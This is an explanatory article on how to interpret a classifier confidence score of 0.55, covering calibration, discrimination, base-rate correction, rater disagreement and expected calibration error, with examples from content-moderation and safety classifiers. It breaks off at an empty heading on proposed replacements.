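# What a classifier's confidence score of 0.55 means: calibration and discrimination between risk levels

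## What a confidence score is and what 0.55 can refer to

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, disease-screening tools, and the systems AI companies use to find dangerous requests in chatbot conversations. Along with the class, most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, usually called "confidence" or "score".

Suppose a classifier labels a conversation between a user and a chatbot "high risk, confidence 0.55". A reviewer must then decide whether to close the account, read the full conversation or move on. The reviewer would naturally take the score to mean a 55% chance that the conversation contains something harmful. Whether that is correct depends on how the classifier produced the number and on whether anyone has compared its past scores with what reviewers later found.

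The classes in this example are ordered risk levels, such as low, medium and high. The order matters because confusing medium with high is usually a smaller mistake than confusing low with high.

### From input to verdict

Most classification systems first compute a score for each class and then turn the scores into a decision (Ferrer, 2022, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*). The scores start out as logits, which are raw numbers with no upper or lower limit.

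Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a small case in which a classifier judges whether a film review is positive. The classifier extracts six features from the text, among them three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones. It multiplies each feature by a weight that it learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results and a constant. The total, 0.833, is the logit. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

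σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0.833 gives a score of 0.70 for "positive". A logit of 0 gives 0.50, and larger logits bring the score closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. Solving the formula for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a score of 0.55 comes from a logit of about 0.20 and a score of 0.95 from a logit of about 2.94. In the film-review classifier, one more positive word adds 2.5 to the logit, which moves a review from 0.55 to about 0.94.

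With three or more classes the softmax function does the same job. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores sum to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

If the logits are 0 for low risk, 0.7 for medium and 1.3 for high, their exponentials are 1.00, 2.01 and 3.67, which sum to 6.68. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, here high risk, and outputs that score as its confidence.

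Whether 0.55 is a high score depends on the number of classes. The German institute appliedAI notes in an overview of calibration that the highest of n scores that sum to 1 cannot be lower than 1/n. With two classes the minimum is 0.50, so 0.55 is close to the lowest confidence the classifier can report. With ten classes the minimum is 0.10, so 0.55 is fairly high.

Some classifiers treat each category of harm as a separate yes-or-no question, so their scores need not sum to 1. In a sample result from *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its content-moderation service, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence.

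For a yes-or-no question, the system flags a case if its score is at or above a set threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* compares two emails with spam scores of 0.51 and 0.99. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the second does at 0.95. A conversation at 0.55 can therefore trigger an alert in one product but not in another that runs the same classifier. The possible decisions also do not have to match the classes. In Ferrer's medical example, the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

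### How a language model produces the number

Many newer classifiers are language models instructed to label a text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a language model is already a kind of classifier, since it predicts the next word by applying a softmax over its vocabulary. There are four common ways to get a confidence score from one.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probability the model gives to the word or letter stating its verdict. If the model puts 0.44 on "unsafe", 0.36 on "safe" and 0.20 on everything else, then "unsafe" has 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55 of the probability on the two permitted answers. Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, commonly on a scale from 0 to 100, so 55 becomes 0.55. Agreement among repeated answers is the share of runs that give the same verdict. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) suggests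 20 runs, and 11 "high risk" answers out of 20 would give 0.55. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train on the numbers the model computes internally while it processes the text, and the probe's output is the score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) discusses such probes.

These procedures measure different things, so one model can produce four different figures for the same conversation. Agreement between runs also has sampling error. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calculates that estimating the model's underlying rate of "yes" answers to within 0.10 with 95% confidence takes 97 runs in the worst case, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes 385. So 11 out of 20 could easily have been 9 or 13. Even a perfect estimate of that rate would measure only how consistently the model answers, not whether its answers are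 correct.

### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

The base rate of a class is the share of all cases that truly belong to it, regardless of score. If 20 in every 1,000 conversations are high risk, the base rate of high risk is 2%. In practice, the base rate is estimated from the best labels available, which usually come from human reviewers.

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. Of 200 conversations that a calibrated classifier scores 0.55 for high risk, about 110 are high risk. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to whether predictions are correct, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

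Discrimination is how well the scores separate cases of different classes, whatever the scores' absolute size. If three high-risk conversations score 0.55, 0.54 and 0.53 and three harmless ones score 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, discrimination in this small set is perfect because every high-risk conversation scores above every harmless one. This is true even though each score alone suggests roughly even odds.

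A classifier can be calibrated without discriminating between risk levels, and the reverse is also possible. Roitman describes a spam filter that gives every email a score of 0.6 in a mailbox where 60% of the emails are spam. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which emails are spam. The scores for the six conversations have the opposite fault. Every conversation that scored 0.53 or higher is high risk, but if the classifier were calibrated, about half of them would be harmless.

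### Six quantities that can equal 0.55

People use "confidence" loosely, so a figure of 0.55 in a log, dashboard or report on a classifier may be any of the following.

| What 0.55 denotes | What it describes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | One case | How likely is it that this conversation is high risk? |
| Confidence in the chosen label | One case | How likely is it that this verdict is right? |
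| Unscaled score | One case | Does this conversation rank above or below others? |
| Average confidence | A classifier on a dataset | How high does the classifier's confidence tend to be? |
| Accuracy | A classifier on a dataset | What share of its verdicts are right? |
| AUROC | A classifier on a dataset | How often does a high-risk case score above a harmless one? |

The figure in "high risk, confidence 0.55" belongs to a particular conversation, so it should be one of the first three. To treat it as a probability of harm, someone must have checked calibration for the high-risk class by taking past conversations with high-risk scores near 0.55, labeling them reliably, and finding that about 55% were high risk. Those conversations must also resemble the present ones, including in their base rate. A classifier trained on data in which half the conversations were high risk will tend to give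 scores that are too high where only 2% are.

Readers also need to check whether the number measures the probability of harm or its severity. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which documents the filters on its Gemini models, describes two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that a response is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. In one sample output, a response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. Someone who reported the severity score as the probability would make a near-certain case look doubtful.

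Confidence in the chosen label is the same number as the probability of harm when the verdict is "high risk", so the two are easy to confuse, but they differ for any other verdict. If a classifier with two classes returns "low risk, confidence 0.55", its high-risk score is 0.45. With three classes, the high-risk score could be anything from 0 to 0.45, and the reviewer would need to see all three scores.

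Confidence in the label is also checked differently, by counting how many verdicts with a confidence near 0.55 were right. That count can hide a problem with one class. If a classifier gave 100 "low risk" and 100 "high risk" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.55, and 70 of the first group and 40 of the second were right, then 110 of the 200 verdicts were right. That is 55%, so the confidence figures look calibrated, but a "high risk" verdict was right only 40% of the time. appliedAI therefore distinguishes calibration of the top score from calibration for each class, and a reviewer looking at a "high risk" verdict needs calibration for each class.

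An unscaled score lies between 0 and 1 but has no fixed relation to frequency. Squaring every score from a classifier would turn 0.55 into about 0.30 without changing the order of the cases, so if only the order is meaningful, the value 0.55 carries no information on its own. A forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes OpenAI's description of its moderation scores at the time: higher values denoted higher confidence, but the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". A reviewer can usefully check where 0.55 falls among the scores of ordinary traffic. If only one conversation in 1,000 scores that high, the case is unusual whatever its probability of harm. A reviewer would also want to know whether the supplier has changed the model. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the model behind its service and that rules built on the scores may need recalibration.

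Average confidence over a dataset, like other figures that describe a classifier's record on a dataset, cannot be applied to a single conversation. An average of 0.55 might come from a classifier that gives 0.55 every time, or from one that gives 0.40 to half the cases and 0.70 to the rest. Guo and colleagues compare average confidence with accuracy because a large gap between them is a sign of poor calibration. A match is weaker evidence of good calibration. If the second classifier were right on 70% of the cases it scored 0.40 and 40% of the cases it scored 0.70, its confidence and accuracy would both average 0.55, but the individual scores would be badly misleading. Measures such as expected calibration error therefore compare confidence with accuracy within groups of similar confidence. Whether an average describes a dataset or a single case depends on what was averaged. In *Mapping the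 Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025), the final confidence describes a single case because it is an average over repeated answers about the same text.

An accuracy of 0.55 means that 55% of the verdicts were right. How good that is depends on the number of classes and how common each one is. With two equally common classes, it is slightly better than tossing a coin, and with three it is well above the 33% expected from guessing. If only 2% of conversations are high risk, a rule that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, so 55% would be very poor by comparison, even though that rule misses every high-risk conversation. Ferrer notes that when classes are this unequal, accuracy becomes insensitive to errors on the rare class. Interpreting the figure therefore also requires the accuracy on each risk level, the threshold used and the number of cases. The number of cases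 matters because chance alone could explain the difference from 50% if 55 verdicts out of 100 were right, but not if 5,500 out of 10,000 were.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so an AUROC of 0.55 means that the scores hardly separate the two groups. With several risk levels, the figure depends on which groups it compares, since high risk is normally easier to separate from low than from medium. It also depends on how realistic the negative cases were, because obviously harmless conversations are easy to rank below dangerous ones. Only the order of the scores affects AUROC, so a classifier with an AUROC of 0.55 may give every conversation a score above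 0.9, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 may give a particular conversation a score of 0.55.

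## What a score of 0.55 says about a single case

If a classifier's score for "high risk" is calibrated on the traffic where it runs, a reviewer who opens a conversation with a score of 0.55 has a 55% chance of finding harm. This is the most that 0.55 could mean, because real scores may fall well short of that calibration.

The percentage describes all conversations with that score, and the reviewer applies it to one of them. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, a US government guide to tools that predict reoffending, likewise applies a group's rate to one person, in an invented example of someone who scores 6 out of 8. In the example, 60% of people with exactly 6 points reoffended, compared with 80% of the whole "high risk" group. The guide treats that 80% as each member's chance. The same person has a 60% or an 80% chance of reoffending, depending on the comparison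 group. Both figures can be correct, though the narrower group is usually more informative if it contains enough people.

A conversation that scored 0.55 may turn out to be plainly harmless once a reviewer has read it and looked at the user's history. That would not make the score wrong, because the reviewer has information that the classifier lacked.

### Odds and the strength of the evidence

With only two classes, high risk and harmless, a score of 0.55 for high risk leaves 0.45 for harmless. The odds of high risk are 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22 to 1, which means 11 high-risk conversations for every 9 harmless ones.

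How strong the evidence in the text must be to produce those odds depends on the base rate. The odds before anyone looks at the conversation are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed evidence is in a high-risk conversation than in a harmless one. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that a calibrated score of 0.55 implies:

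| Base rate of high risk | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio implied by 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 11 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 121 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1,221 |

In a balanced set, 0.55 reflects almost no evidence. Where one conversation in 1,000 is high risk, the same score reflects very strong evidence.

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 conversations include 100 that are high risk and 9,900 that are harmless. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 score 0.55, and 11 of those are high risk. Then 11% of high-risk conversations got this score but only 0.09% of harmless ones did, so a high-risk conversation was 121 times as likely to get it. Harmless conversations still make up nearly half of the 20 because there are so many more of them overall.

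The 11% is the share of high-risk conversations that score 0.55, while the 55% is the share of conversations scoring 0.55 that are high risk. The two are easy to confuse, and the 2018 essay *Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* calls this mistake "the error of transposed conditionals". A doctor needs the probability of disease given the test result, because the result is known and the disease is not.

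Multiplying the odds by a number adds its natural logarithm to the logit, so a likelihood ratio of 121 adds 4.8. This is slightly less than two positive words add in the film-review classifier.

Base rates in safety data can be low even when many prompts are suspicious. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-response pairs (3.7%) were harmful, largely because models often answered malicious prompts safely. A calibrated score of 0.55 on one of those pairs would imply a likelihood ratio of about 32.

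### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a random sample would contain too few harmful ones. A score that is calibrated on such data will be too high where harm is rare. If the evidence has the same likelihood ratio in both settings, only the prior odds need to change:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

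A score of 0.55 that is calibrated on balanced data, where the prior odds are 1, corresponds to odds of 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. At a base rate of 10%, the prior odds are 1/9, so the corrected odds are 1.22 / 9 = 0.136 and the probability is 0.136 / 1.136, or 12%. At a base rate of 1%, the same score corresponds to a probability of 1.2%, or about one in 80. The score would have to be 0.992 for the true probability to be 55% at that base rate.

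*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the correction for any number of classes. Its starting example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so the resulting classifier's scores are wrong for the general population. The correction multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then divides each result by their total so that the scores sum to 1.

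Adjusting for base rates can change which risk level is most likely. Suppose a classifier trained on equal shares of low, medium and high risk gives a conversation scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. In real traffic, 90% of conversations are low risk, 8% medium and 2% high. Because the training shares were equal, they cancel out, and we can multiply each score by its share of real traffic to get 0.135, 0.024 and 0.011. Dividing by their sum gives adjusted scores of 0.79, 0.14 and 0.06, so the most likely level changes from high risk to low risk.

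The new base rate is often unknown, since nobody has labelled the new cases. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores themselves:

1. Start with the base rates of the training data.
2. Correct every score in the new data using the current base rates.
3. Average the corrected scores for each class to get new base rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rates stop changing.

They tested the procedure on artificial data, using a neural network trained with two equally common classes. When the true base rate of one class in the test data was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached using the true base rate. On three medical datasets with a true base rate of 20%, the estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%, and accuracy rose on all three. The largest gain was on diabetes data, from 67.4% to 76.3%.

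These results are encouraging, but the tests did not include base rates below 10%, and harm is often rarer than that. Overestimating the base rate by 5 points distorts the result much more when the true rate is low. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 6%, a score of 0.55 based on balanced data would be corrected to 7%, about six times the correct figure. Saerens and colleagues also found that correcting scores when the base rate had not changed could slightly reduce accuracy, so they recommend first testing statistically whether it has changed.

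#### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that only the proportions of high-risk and harmless conversations differ between training and use. Within each class, the conversations must look the same in both.

Training examples can differ from real traffic in several ways. The harmless examples may be mostly cooking and homework, while real traffic includes novelists writing about murder and security researchers asking about malware. People who want dangerous help may change their wording once the classifier starts blocking them. A developer may also have gathered training examples by searching for certain words, which selects cases by content as well as by class.

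Suppose that 0.22% of high-risk conversations and 0.18% of harmless ones score 0.55 in the balanced data, but harmless ones get this score three times as often in real traffic as in the balanced data. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.22 to 0.41, so the score is mild evidence against harm. At a base rate of 1%, the probability of harm is 0.4%, while the base-rate correction alone gives 1.2%.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier*, a later paper on this problem, treats each class as a mixture of hidden subclasses whose proportions can change. If "high risk" contained both fraud and weapons requests, the method could adjust to a shift from one to the other. It assumes that requests within each subclass look the same as before, so it would still have trouble with a new kind of attack.

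Because of such differences, no supplier can guarantee calibration for every customer. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) makes this argument about Jev, a general-purpose classifier that gives every company the same probabilities for the same input and prompt. Two companies can define spam identically and still receive different mixes of email. Even if spam and ordinary email look the same at both companies, an email that should score 0.55 where half the emails are spam should score about 0.12 where 10% are spam.

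#### The case of Perspective

Users who overlook the base rate can misread scores from Perspective API, a widely used service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, correcting for the base rate would turn a score of 0.55 into a 6% probability that the comment is toxic.

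Researchers have nonetheless used the scores without adjusting them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test of how often language models produce toxic text, interpreted them as probabilities of toxicity and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5. But a score of 0.5 on a balanced scale has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that the text is toxic equals the base rate.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Higher-scoring comments were more often toxic, but even the highest score band had only about as many toxic comments as benign ones. A classifier calibrated on equal numbers of toxic and benign comments would give scores that are too high in a setting where toxicity is less common. But the base rate is unlikely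 to be the whole explanation. One compliment containing a swear word scored 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic, which suggests that the classifier also misjudged the wording.

### Three risk levels

If three risk levels are equally common, the prior odds of any one level are 1 to 2. A calibrated score of 0.55 then implies a likelihood ratio of 2.44, twice the ratio for two equally common classes.

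The remaining 0.45 can also be split among the other risk levels in different ways. The three conversations below all receive the verdict "low risk, confidence 0.55", but if the score for each level is calibrated, their chances of being high risk are very different.

| Scores for low, medium and high | Chance of high risk | Odds of low against high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | 1% | 55 to 1 |
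| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 22.5% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.55, 0.01, 0.44 | 44% | 1.25 to 1 |

About 10 in 1,000 conversations like the first would be high risk, compared with about 440 in 1,000 like the last. A reviewer who sees only the verdict and its confidence cannot tell these groups apart.

Common summaries of uncertainty, such as margin and entropy, do not solve the problem because they ignore which score belongs to which level. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, and entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the levels. The first and last conversations have the same margin, 0.11, and the same entropy. Swapping the scores for "medium" and "high" leaves both measures unchanged. A log or dashboard therefore needs to show every score with its label, though for three levels two labelled scores are enough, because all three sum to 1.

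The last set of scores, which puts almost nothing on the middle level, would suit a text with two very different readings, such as a death threat that might be a joke between players of a video game. The risk is low if the threat is a joke and high if it is sincere. The first set suits a milder doubt about where low risk ends and medium begins.

Human raters seem to be unsure between neighboring levels of harm more often than between the extremes. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated AI models' responses on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". When two raters differed, it was most often by one step. This evidence doesn't cover classifiers' scores, and a classifier that lacks the context may well be uncertain between the extremes more often than people are.

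### Probability and severity

"High risk" can mean that harm is likely or that the harm would be serious. In the reoffending example, the low, moderate and high groups differ in how often people reoffend, whatever the offence. A chatbot company might use "high" for the most serious subjects, such as weapons or child abuse. In that case, a score of 0.55 for "high" is the probability that the conversation belongs to the most serious class.

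Gemini's safety filters score the probability of harm and its severity separately. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability and low severity, and a historical discussion that mentions violence as an example of the reverse.

Google also gives an example in which a prompt tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and list disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. Although the response targets only the universe, the filter gives it a probability score of 0.72 for harassment and a severity score of 0.31, and blocks it at the strictest blocking threshold.

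Products differ in which scores they use to block content. Google's *Safety settings* explains that filters in the Gemini API for developers use probability alone. In its example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but many people would consider the second sentence more severe. On Google Cloud, the default method uses both scores, although the settings in the web console use only probability. With a filter set to block only "high", the developer API would let through content with a low probability and a high severity, while the default method on Google Cloud would block it.

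A severity score of 0.55 is not a probability, so it cannot be checked by counting how many cases turned out to be harmful, and the odds and base-rate calculations above do not apply to it. Combining probability and severity into one number also loses information. Suppose a company counts low severity as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, then reports the expected severity. A conversation with a 90% chance of medium and a 10% chance of high gets 0.55, but so does one with a 45% chance of low and a 55% chance of high.

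### Cases on which people disagree

A middling score can also come from disagreement among the people who label the data. Imagine 100 conversations with a calibrated score of 0.55. Everyone who reads them in full might agree on which 55 are harmful and which 45 are harmless, even though the classifier cannot separate them. Or all 100 may be borderline cases that 55% of people would call harmful. If one randomly chosen person labels each conversation, about 55 will be labeled "harmful" in either case, so a calibration check cannot distinguish the two.

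Some classifiers learn directly from disagreement among raters. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between 3 and 10 people rated each comment in Perspective's training data, and the label was the share who found it toxic. If 6 out of 10 did, the label was 0.6. A classifier that learned this task perfectly would give 0.55 to a comment that 55% of readers find toxic, and more information about the comment wouldn't change that score.

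Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective scores do not correspond to agreement among raters, to severity or to how common toxicity is. Users therefore can't assume that a score is the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) reads the scores this way, explaining 0.7 as 7 out of 10 people finding a comment toxic. A classifier's final score can measure something different from what the classifier learned from, especially after the developer has rescaled the scores.

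People often disagree when labelling safety data, and a high overall agreement rate can hide this. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses and agreed on 92.6%. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that both marked 93 pairs as harmful and that they disagreed on another 78. They therefore disagreed on 46% of the 171 pairs that at least one of them considered harmful.

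The base rate also depends on the rater. It is 15% by the first person's labels and 10% by the second's. Correcting a balanced-data score of 0.55 for these base rates gives 18% and 12%, respectively.

*DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, found similar difficulty. Its raters disagreed on whether a response was harmful in 143 of 525 cases. Another rater then judged those 143 and called 57 (40%) harmful. Where the original raters had agreed, the share was 17.5%. A score of 0.40 would therefore have been calibrated for the disputed cases as a group and would have reflected their real ambiguity.

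People sometimes disagree with the labels a classifier learned from. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models (language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe). The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of prompts, changed from safe to harmful for 15.2%, and changed from harmful to safe for 12.3%. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, and 7.0% of the rest.

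The chance that a comment is labelled toxic also depends on who rates it. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A comment with a 55% chance under one pool of raters could therefore have a different chance under another.

Disagreement also makes a correct score harder to define. Many datasets take the majority's answer as the truth. If 55% of a very large group consider each of 100 conversations harmful, the majority label is "harmful" all 100 times. If a classifier gives each one 0.55, its scores then look far too low, even though they match the group's opinion exactly. With smaller panels, the result depends on their size. A panel of three drawn at random from that group would vote "harmful" 57% of the time, and a panel of nine 62% of the time.

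*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that majority labels are the wrong standard for tasks on which people disagree. It proposes comparing a classifier's scores for each case with the distribution of people's answers to that case. By that standard, 0.55 is a good score for a conversation that splits people 55 to 45, but a poor one if everyone agrees.

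To find out which kind of case a 0.55 is, a reviewer can show the full conversation to several people and ask them to judge it separately. If nearly all of them agree, the classifier probably lacked information or failed to use it. If they split, they may also lack information, such as the user's intent, and more context could lead them to agree. If people who know all the relevant facts still disagree, a better classifier would not resolve the disagreement, and the company would need a clearer definition of "high risk".

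## Calibration, or whether the score matches how often it is right

A yes-or-no classifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

Y is 1 if the case truly belongs to the class and 0 if it does not, and the vertical bar means "among cases with". This is the earlier definition in symbols. It applies to each score separately, so a classifier can be calibrated at 0.55 but not at 0.95.

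### Four versions of the requirement

With three or more risk levels, "calibrated" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that scores are right on average, so the mean score for "high" equals the share of conversations that are high risk. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the calibration error is at least as large as the difference between these two numbers, so any difference proves that the classifier is miscalibrated. A match is only weak evidence of calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

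*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) sets out three stricter versions of calibration. Top-label calibration concerns only the confidence in the chosen label, so 55% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.55 must be right. Class-wise calibration applies the yes-or-no formula to each risk level separately. Whole-vector calibration concerns all the scores together, so among conversations scored 0.15 for low, 0.30 for medium and 0.55 for high, 15% must actually be low, 30% medium and 55% high.

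A classifier can pass the top-label test and still fail badly on the level that matters most. Suppose 1,000 conversations all get the same three scores, and reviewers then establish the true levels:

| Risk level | Score | Conversations expected | Conversations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.55 | 550 | 550 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 400 | 150 |
| High | 0.05 | 50 | 300 |

The classifier labels every conversation "low risk, confidence 0.55" and is right 55% of the time, so it passes the top-label test. But there are six times as many high-risk conversations as the scores imply, and a company that ignores "low risk" verdicts would miss all 300 of them.

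The class-wise test detects this error but can miss others. For example, two equally large groups of conversations might have scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, with the last score in each being for "high". If none of the first group and 20% of the second are high risk, then 10% of all these conversations are high risk. That matches the "high" score of 0.10, even though the score is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

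Only the whole-vector test would reveal that, and it needs a lot of data. With scores rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible combinations for three levels and 92,378 for ten classes, and most would contain few cases or none. Silva Filho (2020), in *Evaluation metrics and proper scoring rules*, calls measuring this version of calibration an open problem.

### Drawing a reliability diagram and computing ECE

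Few cases share the same score, so a calibration check usually groups them into score ranges called bins. The table below covers 1,000 verdicts from an invented classifier with two classes, so confidence starts at 0.50 and five bins are enough.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
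| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.028 |

A reliability diagram plots average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each bin. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal. The first bin lies above it, so the classifier was right more often than its confidence implied (underconfidence). The other four lie below it (overconfidence).

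Many diagrams show bars instead of points, and the bars are easy to misread. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) gives an example in which the bar for scores from 0 to 0.1 has a height of 0.08. That looks close to the middle of the bin, but the average score in the bin is only 0.02. A good diagram therefore marks the average score in each bin, and also shows how many cases the bin contains.

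Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The ECE is the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, averaged over the bins and weighted by each bin's share of all cases. Here it is 0.062, so confidence is off by about 6 percentage points on average. The largest gap in any bin, 0.07, is the maximum calibration error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests this measure for risk-averse uses, because an average can hide a large error in a small bin.

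The same calculation can check the scores for "high", using bins from 0 to 1, the "high" score in place of confidence, and the share of cases that are high risk in place of accuracy. Class-wise ECE repeats this for every class and averages the results. In a 30-case example by Silva Filho, class-wise ECE is 0.18, but one bin has a much larger gap. Its seven cases have an average score of 0.77 for a class that only two of them belong to.

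### Sampling error

The first and last bins have the same gap, 0.07, but only the last is good evidence of miscalibration. Even if the true accuracy at 0.55 were 55%, 100 verdicts would rarely include exactly 55 right ones. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 0.05, and 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 45 to 65 right. The 62 in the first bin could therefore easily be chance. In the last bin the standard error is only 0.0085, so the gap is about eight standard errors.

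The same calculation applies when the true accuracy is unknown. If 55 of 100 verdicts are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is roughly 45% to 65%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes about 380 cases.

If one conversation in 500 scores near 0.55, a random sample would need 190,000 conversations to include 380 of these. It takes much less human work to score all the traffic first and then have people label a random selection of the conversations near 0.55.

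### Faults of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the first two bins in the table gives an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.61, which are close because the underconfidence in one bin offsets the overconfidence in the other. ECE then falls from 0.062 to 0.052, although the classifier and the data are the same. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, warn that analysts can "fudge results" by their choice of bins, deliberately or not, which is a particular problem for regulators who want a common standard.

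Small samples push ECE upwards because it ignores the direction of chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, so they don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated bin of 100 cases at 0.55 has an average gap of about 0.04. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated this effect for Laya, an open model that assigns probabilities to options the user supplies. When confidence was perfectly calibrated, about one in 20 simulations still gave an ECE of roughly 0.20 or more with 25 questions, and 0.05 or more with 681 questions.

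A resampling test can show whether an observed ECE is larger than chance would explain. It assumes that the scores are correct, draws random labels according to them, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. In Silva Filho's illustration, 26% of the simulated values were above 0.32, so an observed ECE of 0.32 would be unremarkable. Only 1% were above 0.37, so an observed ECE of 0.37 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

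Errors can also cancel within a bin. If 50 verdicts have a confidence of 0.52 and 35 are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.58 and 20 are right, the bin has an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 55%. Its gap is zero even though the more confident verdicts were right less often.

The overall ECE can be just as misleading when overconfidence on one type of question cancels out underconfidence on another. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic items, which another language model had written and labelled. The overall ECE was 0.073. On questions with twelve options, average confidence was 0.95 and accuracy was 72%. On questions with three to five options, average confidence was 0.63 and accuracy was 69%. Computing ECE separately for each type of question and averaging the results gave 0.143, about twice the overall figure.

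Finally, ECE gives a gap the same weight at every level of confidence. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that a gap of 0.05 matters far more at 0.95 than at 0.55. At 0.55, overconfidence of 0.05 means 50% of verdicts are wrong instead of 45%. At 0.95, it means 10% are wrong instead of 5%, twice as many errors as a user would expect.

### Proposed replacements

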